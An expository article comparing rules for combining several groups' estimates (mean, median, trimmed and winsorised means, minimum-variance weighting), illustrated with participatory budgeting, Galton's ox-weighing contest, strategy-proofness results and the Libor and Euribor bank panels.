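# Combining several groups' estimates of a project's value: mean, median, trimmed and winsorised means, and minimum-variance weighting

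## The problem, and five rules for combining estimates

A rule for combining estimates turns several people's or groups' judgements of the same quantity into a single number. The most familiar rule is the arithmetic mean. Statisticians have developed others, many of them for data in which a few values lie far from the rest, and banks, forecasters and funding bodies have applied some of these to human judgements. The choice of rule matters little when the estimates agree, but it can affect who gets funded when they disagree and funding decisions depend on the result.

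Participatory budgeting, in which members of a community decide which public projects to fund from a fixed budget, is a concrete setting for the problem. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. More than 7,000 jurisdictions now have it, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). Greensboro, North Carolina, allocates about 100,000 dollars per city district this way, while Paris allocated roughly 75 million euros in 2023. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) describes the steps most processes follow. Residents propose projects. The organisers shortlist the feasible ones, and either municipal experts or the proposers work out what each would cost. Residents then vote, and the municipality later reports on the winning projects' progress.

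In *A knapsack for collective decision-making*, Ge, Böttcher and colleagues (2024) study a variant in which each stakeholder group estimates the value of each project. A central agency must combine these estimates into one value per project before it can choose which projects to select.

Most real participatory budgets never produce such numbers. Residents typically tick the projects they like, and officials fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Goel (2015) and co-authors doubted that voters know their own values precisely, and pointed out that there is no established unit for reporting them. Their ballots instead ask each voter to pick a set of projects that fits the budget, or to compare projects by benefit per dollar. These objections are weaker when value has a natural unit and the judges have some way to measure it. Ge and colleagues give the example of a wind farm,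 whose value might be the energy it will yield over a set period. The rules below need estimates like these, which measure the same thing on a common scale.

### Choosing projects under a budget

Once every project has a cost and a value, picking the best set is a knapsack problem, after the hiker who wants to carry the most valuable load without exceeding a weight limit. Give project i the value v_i and the cost w_i, let W be the budget, and let x_i be 1 if the agency funds the project and 0 if it does not. The task is to choose the x's so that

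x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … is as large as possible, while x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … ≤ W.

The best selection of projects need not use the whole budget. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with five items and a knapsack of capacity 15. The best selection weighs 12 and is worth 30, while another fills the knapsack exactly and is worth 28.

The rest of the argument uses a smaller example from *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026), in which three projects cost 4, 3 and 2 and the budget is 7. The agency can afford any two projects but not all three. Call them A, B and C, in that order, and suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 20 and B is worth 13. Funding A and B yields 33. Funding A and C yields 20 plus the value of C, which is always better than funding B and C because A is worth more than B. So the choice depends on whether C's combined value is above or below 13.

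Five groups have valued C. Their estimates are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41.

### What an estimate contains

Ge and colleagues write group j's estimate of project i as

v_ij = v_i + ε_ij,

where v_i is the true value, the benefit the project would in fact bring, and ε_ij is the amount by which the group departs from it. If C is really worth 10, the five departures are −2, −1, 0, +2 and +31. Nobody can compute them at the time, of course, because nobody knows v_i.

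The assumption that a project has a true value, the same whoever judges it, is substantive because it treats the groups' estimates as evidence about a fact. Han and colleagues take this view even of ordinary approval votes. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents choose among about twenty projects with a million dollars a year to spend, and they see only a brief description of each, so a vote is partly a guess about whether the project will work. In their model, each voter receives an independent, unreliable signal of each project's quality and votes accordingly. When all projects cost the same and better projects are more likely to give a good impression, several common voting rules get closer to choosing the best possible set as the number of voters grows. But when costs can differ without limit, no rule can guarantee more than half the best attainable value, however many people vote.

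If a group judged the same project afresh many times, its *bias* would be its average error. A group whose estimates average 3 too high has a bias of 3. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the group's estimates from their own mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, and measures scatter in the same units as the estimates. Ge and colleagues assume that errors have no bias and follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ_ij, which they call the perception error. A group with a perception error of 2, judging a project truly worth 10, will give an estimate between 8 and 12 about two times in three. In their model, σ_ij grows with the distance between the project's subject and the group's expertise.

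Two groups' errors are *independent* if learning that one group guessed too high doesn't help predict whether the other did. How much averaging helps depends heavily on independence. If five groups each have a perception error of 2 and their errors are independent, the mean of their estimates has a variance of 4/5 and a standard deviation of about 0.9. If all five copied the same consultant's forecast, the standard deviation of the mean is still 2, and four of the estimates add no information. A shared bias is worse, because no rule for combining the estimates can remove it. Adding 3 to every estimate raises the result of every rule below by 3.

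### The five rules

Ge and colleagues compare twelve ways of combining estimates, some of which first convert the numbers into rankings or yes-or-no votes. The five rules below use the numbers directly. Each is a weighted mean, which multiplies every estimate by a weight and adds the results, with the weights summing to 1. The rules differ only in how they set the weights.

For a single project, sort the N estimates from lowest to highest and write them x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N. The arithmetic mean, or equal weighting, gives each of them the weight 1/N:

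mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

For project C, the mean is 80/5 = 16, even though four of the five groups valued the project at 12 or below.

The median is the middle estimate, x_((N+1)/2), when N is odd, and halfway between the two middle ones when N is even. Here it is 10. Replacing 41 with 410 would leave it at 10, because the estimates away from the middle affect the median only through their order.

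Between these two lies a compromise with an adjustable setting p, a whole number smaller than N/2. The trimmed mean drops the p lowest and p highest estimates and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x_(p+1) + … + x_(N−p)) / (N − 2p).

With p = 1, the 8 and the 41 drop out, and the mean of 9, 10 and 12 is 10.33.

The winsorised mean, which takes its name from the biostatistician Charles P. Winsor, keeps all N places but pulls the extremes in. Each of the p lowest estimates becomes a copy of the lowest one kept, each of the p highest a copy of the highest one kept, and the mean of the altered list is the result:

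winsorised mean = ((p+1)·x_(p+1) + x_(p+2) + … + x_(N−p−1) + (p+1)·x_(N−p)) / N.

The list for C becomes 9, 9, 10, 12, 12, and its mean is 10.4. Unlike trimming, this rule still counts an outlying group's estimate as high or low, but its exact figure no longer matters. Both rules give the plain mean when p is 0, and the median when p is so high that only one of the original estimates is kept. With three groups, p = 1 is high enough.

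Minimum-variance weighting works differently, because its weights depend on who gave an estimate and not on where the estimate falls in the order. Each group's weight is proportional to 1/σ², one over the square of its perception error:

v′ = (v₁/σ₁² + … + v_N/σ_N²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_N²).

If errors are independent and unbiased, no other set of weights gives a combined value with a smaller variance. Suppose the groups that said 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41 have perception errors of 4, 2, 1, 2 and 20. Then 1/σ² is 0.0625, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0.0025. The weighted estimates add up to 15.8525, the weights to 1.565, and the combined value is 10.13. (The formula breaks down if some group has a perception error of exactly zero; Ge and colleagues then use that group's estimate alone.)

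The table gives the weight that each estimate of C receives, rounded to three places.

| Rule | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 41 | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean, p = 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 10.33 |
| Winsorised mean, p = 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Minimum variance | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.639 | 0.160 | 0.002 | 10.13 |

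Of the five rules, only the mean puts C above the threshold of 13, where it takes B's place in the budget. If C is really worth 10, an agency that uses the mean gets 30 units of benefit when it could have had 33.

That is an argument against the mean only if 41 is the wrong estimate. If the fifth group is right, A and C together are worth 61, and the four cautious rules have given up 28 units to avoid a loss of 3. The agency cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which case it is in. Cautious rules can also be less precise when nothing is wrong with the data. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, notes that the mean is an optimal estimator when the data are normal. The median holds up when they are not, but it tends to be less precise than the best available rule. Alternatives such as trimming are meant to balance robustness and precision.

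Minimum-variance weighting gives nearly the same answer as the median. With the perception errors above, the combined value has a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 4.1 for the plain mean and 1 for the best single group. All of this gain comes from knowing the σ's, which the median does not need. If the agency wrongly believed that the fifth group's perception error was 1 instead of 20, the combined value would jump to 22.1, further out than the plain mean. As Ge and colleagues point out, the rule also requires groups to disclose how expert they are so that somebody can weight them, which the median and the trimmed mean do not.

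### Why a group may be far from the others

The number 41 could have come about in at least three ways, and they call for different treatment.

The fifth group's miss may be an honest error. A group with a perception error of 20 will miss by 31 or more in either direction about one time in eight. A group with a perception error of 1 would practically never miss by that much, and a sensible agency would conclude that it had misjudged the group. If the miss is an honest error, there is a straightforward case for reducing the fifth group's influence. Trimming, winsorising and the median do this without using any information about the group, while minimum-variance weighting uses what the agency knows about it.

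Or the group may have exaggerated. Rey and Maly warn against reading a ballot as a record of what the voter thinks, partly because voters may be unable to express their preferences accurately and because almost none of the surveyed voting rules prevents strategic voting. Suppose the fifth group privately believes C is worth 10 but wants it built. Reporting 41 instead of 10 raises the mean from 9.8 to 16, and every further 5 units of exaggeration adds 1. Under the trimmed mean, the same exaggeration raises the result from 9.67 to 10.33, and exaggerating more doesn't raise it further.

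Minimum-variance weighting protects well against exaggeration by a group with a large σ, but very little against exaggeration by an expert group. The third group, with a perception error of 1, holds 64 per cent of the weight. If it reported 14.5 instead of 10, C's combined value would just pass 13 and the project would be funded. A report of 14.5 would not look odd in a list that also contains 12 and 41. A perception error measures how well a group can judge, so an agency that uses it to decide how much to trust a group is assuming that the group will report its true estimate.

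The remaining possibility is that the fifth group is neither mistaken nor lying: the project really does affect it differently. Ge and colleagues separate this case from the others by splitting ε_ij in two. *Perception noise* is the error of a group that lacks the means to evaluate a project properly. *Tangible impact* is a real benefit or harm that the project brings to that group in particular, which the group may know exactly. A large renewable-energy facility might damage a historical or sacred site, or cost a district its tourism or farming, while it creates jobs for people elsewhere. The fuller model is

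v_ij = v_i + tangible impact on group j + perception noise of group j.

The tangible impacts may cancel out across groups, all run in one direction, or scatter at random. In the cancelling case that Ge and colleagues describe, some groups gain an amount δ, equally many lose δ, and the rest are unaffected. With an odd number of groups and no perception noise, the mean and the median both give exactly v_i. Cancellation is a convenient assumption, though, and may not hold for real projects.

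Suppose five groups of equal size each report accurately what a project would do for them. Four would gain 12, 11, 10 and 9, and the fifth would lose 50, for a combined loss of 8. The mean is −1.6, which has the right sign. The median is 10, and so are the trimmed and winsorised means with p = 1. Following any of these three would mean recommending a project that does more harm than good, because they ignore the size of the fifth group's loss. Minimum-variance weighting doesn't solve the problem, since it gives more weight to groups that know their own gain or loss more precisely, regardless of how large that gain or loss is.

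So when impacts differ, the low estimate is information about the total benefit, and a rule designed to resist outliers discards it. With perception noise alone, a project has a value independent of the groups, and a rule can be judged by how close it comes to that value. With tangible impacts, the groups' different estimates can all be correct. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this in their closing discussion, where they say that the intrinsic value of a project would then be the aggregated value v_i′ itself. If so, no rule is more accurate than another, because the choice of rule defines what the community means by a project's value. Using the mean amounts to counting total benefit, at least when the groups are the same size. The median of an odd number of groups is positive exactly when a majority gains, so a community that uses it has chosen something close to majority rule, and a project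 can get a positive value even if a minority would lose heavily. Ge and colleagues' simulations include only perception noise, so they don't address this issue.

Participants do not always know which question they are answering. In the Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, residents chosen by lot distribute money to cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, report that in 2024 several members were unsure whether to judge by their own tastes or on behalf of the whole city. The following year the committee separated the two tasks. Small groups scored projects against eight aims agreed in advance, such as supporting newcomers or bringing people together, and each member also had 20 points to spend on personal favourites. Each kind of judgement controlled half the budget. The 38 members funded 43 of 121 proposals, for 378,901 Swiss francs. The committee's algorithm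 was not one of the five rules, and its points were not estimates of a measurable benefit, but the two questions can be separated in the same way when combining estimates.

An agency could likewise ask each group for two numbers, one for the project's value to the community in general and one for its effect on the group itself. A median, a trimmed mean or expertise weights would suit the community estimates, where an outlier is probably a mistake. The agency would have to add up the effects on each group in full, including the loss of 50. Unfortunately, groups have the most reason to inflate these figures, and outsiders are least able to check them. Any rule that caps them to discourage lying will also cap the losses of a group that is telling the truth.

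## Galton's ox contest: the mean against the median

People have argued over the mean and the median for more than a century, and the most famous evidence comes from a contest at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors could buy a card for sixpence and write down their guess of what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and reported the guesses in *Vox Populi* (1907).

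About 800 people entered. Galton threw out 13 cards as defective or illegible and sorted the other 787. Half of the estimates lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, and nine in ten between 1,074 and 1,293 lb. The median, or middle estimate, was 1,207 lb. The ox weighed 1,198 lb, so the median was 9 lb too high, an error of less than 1 per cent.

The contest offered good conditions for combining estimates. As Galton noted, the fee discouraged joke entries, the prize gave everyone a reason to try, and no one had made speeches to sway the guesses. Groups estimating the value of a project they stand to gain from have weaker reasons to be accurate.

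Galton's article did not give the mean. Two weeks later, a reader, R. H. Hooker, wrote to *Nature* to ask for it, and estimated it at 1,196 lb from the published percentiles. In his reply, Galton (1907) gave the mean of all the cards as 1,197 lb, but did not mention that it was closer to the true weight than his median.

The mean was even closer to the ox's weight than the published figures suggested. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found errors in two of those figures. According to the organiser's letter, the ox weighed 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 lb, which is 1,197 lb. The estimate on the middle card, number 394 of 787, was 1,208 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median but the wrong weight, and gave an error of 11 lb that didn't match the difference between them. He seems to have tried to make the numbers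 agree by changing the median instead of correcting the weight.

| | As published in 1907 | As corrected by Wallis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ox | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Median estimate | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean estimate | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb too high | 11 lb too high |
| Error of the mean | 1 lb too low | none |

So the mean was exactly right. Wallis adds that trimming would not have helped, because it only moves the result from 1,197 towards 1,208.

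One contest can't settle which rule is better in general, but the median's accuracy in this one is no reason to prefer it to the mean. The estimates had a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, so the mean of 787 independent estimates would typically vary by about 2 lb from one such crowd to the next, and the mean's error of zero was partly luck. Both rules did very well compared with individuals. Going by Galton's percentiles, even the median was closer than nearly nine in ten of the competitors.

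### Galton's two arguments

In his reply to Hooker, Galton declined to enter the technical debate about means and medians, and said his main point had been about voting. He had made that point a week before *Vox Populi*, in a letter to *Nature* headed "One Vote, One Value". Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes the letter's two examples, a jury assessing damages and a council deciding how much money to grant. In each case, every member names a sum, all members should have equal authority, and somebody has to combine the sums into one figure.

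Galton complained, as Pearson quotes him, that the mean "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". A juror whose estimate is £1,000 above the average of the others moves the mean ten times as far as one whose estimate is £100 above it, whereas the median counts each of them as one vote for a higher value.

The argument depends on the extreme voters being cranks. Galton thought the wildest guesses in Plymouth came from people who knew little about cattle, but the low guesses among them helped pull the mean down from about 1,208 to the correct answer.

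He also pointed out that removing one estimate can shift the median by only half a place in the order, while it may change the mean of a small group a great deal. This is true, but half a place can be a large change in value if neighbouring estimates are far apart. If three council members propose 10, 12 and 90, the median is 12. Removing the 10 raises the median to 51, while the mean rises less, from 37.3 to 51. The median is stable when estimates cluster around the middle, but it can be very unstable when a group has split into two camps.

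Galton's other argument was that a majority of voters will reject any sum except the median as too high or too low. Suppose an odd number of voters all name different sums. If the council picks a sum above the median, the median voter and everyone below, who together form a majority, will find it too high. Likewise, a majority will find any sum below the median too low.

In Plymouth, following this argument would have given the crowd the wrong answer. Wallis reports that only one competitor guessed 1,197 lb, on the card ranked 353rd from the bottom. Another 434 cards, 55 per cent of the total, had higher guesses. If the crowd had voted on whether the ox weighed more than 1,197 lb, the majority would have wrongly said yes.

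The majority argument is therefore about who should have authority over the result, and it is most persuasive when there is no true value to estimate. A council choosing the size of a grant may have no correct answer, and a sum that most members consider too high is hard to defend to them. An agency estimating how much energy a wind farm will produce has less reason to care what the majority would reject.

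Nobody knows how much of the crowd's success was due to expertise. F. H. Perry-Coste, a correspondent from Cornwall, wrote that most entrants in such contests were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and that Galton had therefore recorded a *vox expertorum*, a voice of experts. Galton suspected otherwise, partly because 800 seemed too many for a crowd of experts, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards include the competitor's occupation. The physicist Oliver Lodge asked him for a weighted mean as well as a plain one, according to Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for the letters, *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* (1907). But the cards had no information about skill, and as Wallis notes, a single contest provides no track record for calculating weights.

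### The price of the median

If the estimates scatter symmetrically around the true value, the mean and the median both estimate that value, but one may come closer on average. Statisticians compare them by *efficiency*, here the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median for the same number of judges. If the efficiency is 0.5, the median needs twice as many judges to be as precise as the mean.

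Take N judges with independent, normally distributed errors and the same standard deviation σ. The variance of their mean is σ²/N. For the median, start with the share of judges whose estimates fall below the true value. It varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), like the share of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. To convert a shift in this share into a shift in the median, divide by f, the density of estimates at the centre. Where estimates are tightly packed, the median has to move only a little to pass many judges. For large N this gives

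variance of the median ≈ 1 / (4Nf²).

For a normal distribution, f² at the centre is 1/(2πσ²). The variance of the median is then πσ²/(2N), and its efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, or about 64 per cent. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) says that the median "squanders" about 36.3 per cent of its data. The median of 100 judges' estimates is about as precise as the mean of 64.

The median loses less efficiency relative to the mean when the panel is small. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the median an efficiency of 74 per cent for three judges, 70 per cent for five and 67 per cent for nine. Panels with an even number of members do better than panels one member larger or smaller because their median is the average of the two middle estimates. With six judges, the efficiency is 78 per cent. In the earlier example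 of five independent groups with a perception error of 2 each, using the median instead of the mean raises the standard deviation of the combined value from 0.9 to about 1.1. An agency might well accept that increase in exchange for protection against a bad estimate.

All these figures assume normal errors, which make very large misses extremely rare. Suppose instead that nine estimates in ten come from careful judges, and one in ten from judges whose errors have a standard deviation k times as large. John D. Cook, who writes about applied statistics, points out that such a mixture can look normal to the eye. If δ is the share of careless judges, the large-sample efficiency of the median is

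(2/π) × (1 − δ + δ/k)² × (1 − δ + δk²).

With δ = 0.1, the mean and the median are equally precise when k is 3. When k is 5, the mean needs 1.8 times as many judges to match the median's precision, and when k is 10, it needs almost six times as many. A few careless judges are enough to make the median more precise than the mean, even when every judge is honest and the errors are symmetrical.

The extreme case is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows that in samples of 2 to 200 draws from such a distribution, the median stays close to the centre, while stray values keep the sample mean from settling. The Student-t distributions lie between the Cauchy and the normal. John D. Cook's *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* shows that the median loses its advantage as their tails thin towards those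 of the normal curve.

### Lopsided estimates

The guesses in Plymouth had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which should have favoured the median, but they were also lopsided, and this decided the result. The lower quartile was 45 lb below Galton's median and the upper quartile only 29 lb above it. Galton called this a "curious anomaly" and thought competitors might have used several different methods of judging weight.

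When estimates are lopsided, the mean and the median differ. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe each as the answer to a different minimisation problem. The median minimises the total distance from the estimates, and the mean minimises the total *squared* distance. Squaring gives large gaps much more weight, so the mean moves further than the median towards a long tail.

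Whether the mean or the median is closer to the true value depends on how people err. In a large group, the mean will be close if the errors average out to zero, and the median will be close if each judge is as likely to guess too high as too low. In Plymouth 434 people guessed too high and 352 too low, but the low guesses missed by more on average, so the errors in pounds balanced and the mean was closer than the median.

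The median can easily be more accurate than the mean. Suppose a project is worth 100, and its judges are as likely to halve the value as to double it. Estimates of 50, 100 and 200 have a median of 100 and a mean of 116.7. Errors of this kind are plausible for sums of money, which can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, and they would make the mean too high even in a very large group.

Dietrich and List point out that if the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for earthquake severity is arbitrary, then the average of several experts' estimates is arbitrary too, because it depends on the scale. The median of an odd number of estimates is the same expert's figure on either scale. An agency that values projects in money or kilowatt-hours doesn't have this problem, but one that asks for scores from 1 to 10 might.

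### How many bad estimates a rule can survive

Efficiency describes typical performance, while the *breakdown point* describes the worst case. It is the smallest share of the estimates that can move the combined result arbitrarily far if those estimates are bad enough. For the mean of N estimates it is 1/N, since a single estimate can move the mean any distance. In large groups this is practically zero, the figure that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives. For the median it is one half, and no other sensible rule does better, because once half of the estimates are bad, the numbers alone don't show which half to believe. Trimming falls between the mean and the median, and the banks behind the Libor and Euribor interest rates used it.

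One card reading a billion pounds would have raised the mean of the Plymouth guesses by more than a million pounds, but raising the median that much would have taken 394 such cards.

The median can still move a lot despite its high breakdown point. The five groups that valued project C at 8, 9, 10, 12 and 41 have a median of 10. If the two lowest groups both reported a million instead, the median would be 41. They could not push it any higher, because 41 is an honest group's estimate, but it would be more than four times the original median, and the agency would now fund the project.

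### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

If the three members of a council think the right grant is 100, 200 and 600, and report these figures, the median is 200 and the mean is 300.

Under the median, the member who wants 600 gains nothing by asking for 1,000 or 10,000, because the middle figure is still 200. Asking for less than 200 would only lower the grant. Likewise, the member who wants 100 changes nothing by reporting zero, and would raise the grant by reporting more than 200. The third member, who wants 200, already gets that amount, so no member can do better by misreporting.

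If the grant is the mean of the reports, the member who wants 600 can get it by reporting 1,500. The others can respond by reporting zero, and the first member then needs to report 1,800 to get 600. If the council caps requests at 1,000, the reports end up at 0, 0 and 1,000, and the grant is 333. The result then depends partly on the cap, which nobody chose as a judgement of the right grant.

The example assumes that members have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has a favourite figure and likes the result less the further it moves from that figure in either direction. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) traces the idea to Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that the median of the reported favourites is then *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. He also showed that the median beats every alternative in a head-to-head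 majority vote, which makes Galton's majority argument precise.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, looked for other rules that have this protection, treat all voters alike and never pick a result that everyone would like to change in the same direction. These rules form a small family built on the median. The organisers add some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters, and take the median of all the ballots. Later writers call the fixed ballots "phantom voters". With two phantoms at zero, the council of three would always grant the lowest figure requested. With both at last year's grant of 150, it would grant 150 unless all three members wanted more or all three wanted less. The mean is not in the family. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects Moulin's description with another,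 based on which coalitions of voters are strong enough to decide the result.

The protection is weaker for project values than for grants, because a group may want the project funded, and so prefer the highest possible combined value, rather than one close to its own estimate. Suppose the group that valued C at 9 reports 50. The list becomes 8, 10, 12, 41, 50, and the median rises from 10 to 12. This is still below the threshold of 13, and reporting a number above 50 wouldn't raise it further. But if the group that said 10 also reports 50, the median is 41. The median limits what one exaggerating group can achieve, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Moulin's result also applies only to a single quantity. If the organisers rescale several medians to fit a budget, as Optimism's Retro Funding did, voters can again gain by misreporting.

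### Several linked quantities

Dietrich and List study groups that have to estimate several quantities that depend on each other. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
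| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's estimates of output per worker and number of workers multiply to that expert's estimate of total output, but the same isn't true of the medians or the means. The median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion, while the median total output is 2,900 billion. The product of the two means is 3,090 billion, while the mean total output is 3,016 billion. An agency would have the same problem if it valued a bridge by multiplying combined estimates of the number of crossings and the benefit per crossing.

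Dietrich and List prove that this is not a quirk of the two rules. When a constraint ties together three or more quantities, so that the conflict only shows when they are considered jointly, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any estimates, as long as each judge's own figures are consistent.
- Its results are always consistent.
- It treats all judges alike.
- When the judges split into two camps, each with its own full set of figures, it has no built-in preference for either set.
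- Its result for each quantity depends only on the estimates of that quantity.
- If a judge switches to the group's figure, that figure stays the same.

The median fails only the consistency condition. The mean also fails the last condition. If half the judges estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the mean is 15, but it rises if one of the judges changes their estimate from 10 to 15.

Dietrich and List also prove that any rule that accepts all consistent estimates must meet the last two conditions to be safe from manipulation, so giving them up has a drawback, even though they seem less important than the rest. A judge manipulates the result by misreporting an estimate in a way that moves a combined figure closer to what the judge really believes. With linked quantities, a rule that meets the first four conditions will therefore sometimes reward a dishonest judge. Judges may not take the opportunity,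 because they would need to know something about the other estimates and may care about being truthful.

Their results on accuracy are more favourable to the median. Suppose that the judges err independently and with the same probabilities, and that each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too low, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too high. Then the probability that the median is exactly right never falls as members are added two at a time, and it approaches 1. Since the true values are consistent with one another, the inconsistencies also disappear in the limit.

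The condition requires each judge to have a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and likewise of not guessing too low. Both can hold only if each judge has some chance of being exactly right, which is realistic for a grade from A to F but much less so for a weight in pounds. Dietrich and List suggest that an idealised version of Galton's crowd might meet the condition, but the real crowd probably did not. If each competitor had at least an even chance of not guessing too high, a crowd of 787 would produce 434 or more overestimates less than once in 400 contests. A crowd ten times as large, drawn from the same kind of people, would most likely have had a median near 1,208 lb again, which would have been stronger evidence that such people tend to guess too high.

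Dietrich and List cite work by Kilinc (2025) that corrects for judges who lean in a known direction by replacing the median with another position in the ranked estimates. In Plymouth the right position was about 45 per cent of the way up from the lowest estimate, but nobody could have known that before weighing the ox.

Dietrich and List consider the assumptions of this first accuracy theorem very unrealistic, mainly because judges talk to one another and share evidence that is sometimes misleading. They prove a weaker theorem that allows for this. Judges need only *tend* to be competent, which means that for any margin, situations where their chance of not erring in a given direction is above one half by that margin must be at least as likely as situations where it is below by the same margin. Their errors need to be independent only after accounting for everything that influences all the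 judges. Larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability levels off short of certainty, because there is always some chance that the situation misleads everybody. Engert (2020), in *Collective Intelligence*, concludes that when a large group is badly wrong, the cause is almost certainly a bias that its members share, because individual errors mostly cancel.

Dietrich and List propose two ways to avoid the inconsistency. The median is consistent if the judges can be ranked so that one who is higher on any quantity is at least as high on all the others, since the same judge is then in the middle every time. The three economic experts can't be ranked this way, because Expert 2 gives the lowest estimate of output per worker and the highest estimate of the number of workers. The other way is to take medians only for some basic quantities and calculate the rest.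 If the basic quantities are output per worker and the number of workers, GDP is 2,756 billion euros, but if they are GDP and the number of workers, GDP is 2,900 billion euros and output per worker is about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. Crossings and benefit per crossing are the natural basic quantities for a bridge, but an economy may have no natural choice, because everything in it affects everything else.

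## The bank panels behind Libor and Euribor: trimmed and winsorised means

Libor and Euribor are benchmark interest rates for loans between large banks. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars have been tied to Libor and related benchmarks, so the method for combining the banks' reports into one number mattered a great deal. For many years, that method was a trimmed mean.

*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes the procedure at the time. For Libor, each panel bank stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. in London. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the reports and averaged the rest. For Euribor, each bank estimated the rate at which one "prime" bank would lend to another, and Thomson Reuters dropped the highest 15 per cent and the lowest 15 per cent before averaging.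 These shares seldom came to a whole number of banks, so the organisers fixed p, the number of reports dropped at each end, for each panel size.

| Rate, June 2012 | Banks on the panel | Dropped at each end (p) | Reports averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Euribor | 43 | 6 | 31 |

The Euribor banks were all estimating the same quantity, so any disagreement between honest banks was error. The Libor banks each reported their own cost of borrowing, and a financially weak bank could truthfully give a higher figure than a sound one. This difference matters for the choice of rule because, even if every bank had been honest, Libor's trimmed mean would have left out the banks with the lowest and highest borrowing costs.

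Banks had two reasons to misreport. A low figure could hide that other banks no longer trusted them, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters suspected in 2008 that this was happening. Banks could also profit by moving the benchmark, because many held derivatives whose value depended on it. The economists Duffie and Stein point out that a trader with a large enough position could profit significantly from a distortion of one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it stood to gain or lose 68 million euros for each basis point. In 2012 US regulators fined Barclays 200 million dollars for false reports and attempted manipulation, and UBS settled for 1.5 billion.

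### One false report in sixteen

The US dollar panel had sixteen banks for most of the years Eisl and colleagues studied, and p was 4. Suppose the banks' honest reports run from 3.00 to 3.15 per cent in steps of 0.01. The mean, median, trimmed mean and winsorised mean are then all 3.075. Now suppose the bank at 3.07 reports 4.07 instead.

The mean rises by 1/16 of a point, or 0.0625, to 3.1375.

Under the trimmed mean, 4.07 is now the highest report and is discarded, along with 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15. But 3.12, previously among the four highest, is now fifth and counts. The average of eight reports has lost 3.07 and gained 3.12, so it rises by 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Eisl and colleagues call it a common misconception that a single bank can't move a trimmed mean. Thomson Reuters would have discarded the false report, but that report would still have affected the average by changing which honest reports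 were discarded.

The winsorised mean rises by slightly less, about 0.0056. The median rises by 0.01, from 3.075 to 3.085. All three robust estimates rise by at most a sixth as much as the mean, though here the median rises the most of the three.

When a bank jumps to the top, every report above its old position moves down one place. Each place from the eighth upwards now holds a rate 0.01 higher than before. The median depends only on the eighth and ninth places, which have both changed. The trimmed mean averages the fifth to twelfth places, and three of those eight are unchanged. The result would be different if a different bank had lied, as the table shows for banks that each add a full point to their honest report.

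| Honest report of the lying bank | Mean | Trimmed mean, p = 4 | Winsorised mean, p = 4 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.0625 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3.07 | 0.0625 | 0.00625 | 0.0056 | 0.01 |
| 3.10 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| 3.12 or more | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the sixteen banks is equally likely to be the liar, all three robust rules move by the same amount on average, about 0.0053. This tie depends on the reports being evenly spaced. Reports usually cluster in the middle, where the median has a shorter distance to move from one report to the next, and this gives it the advantage.

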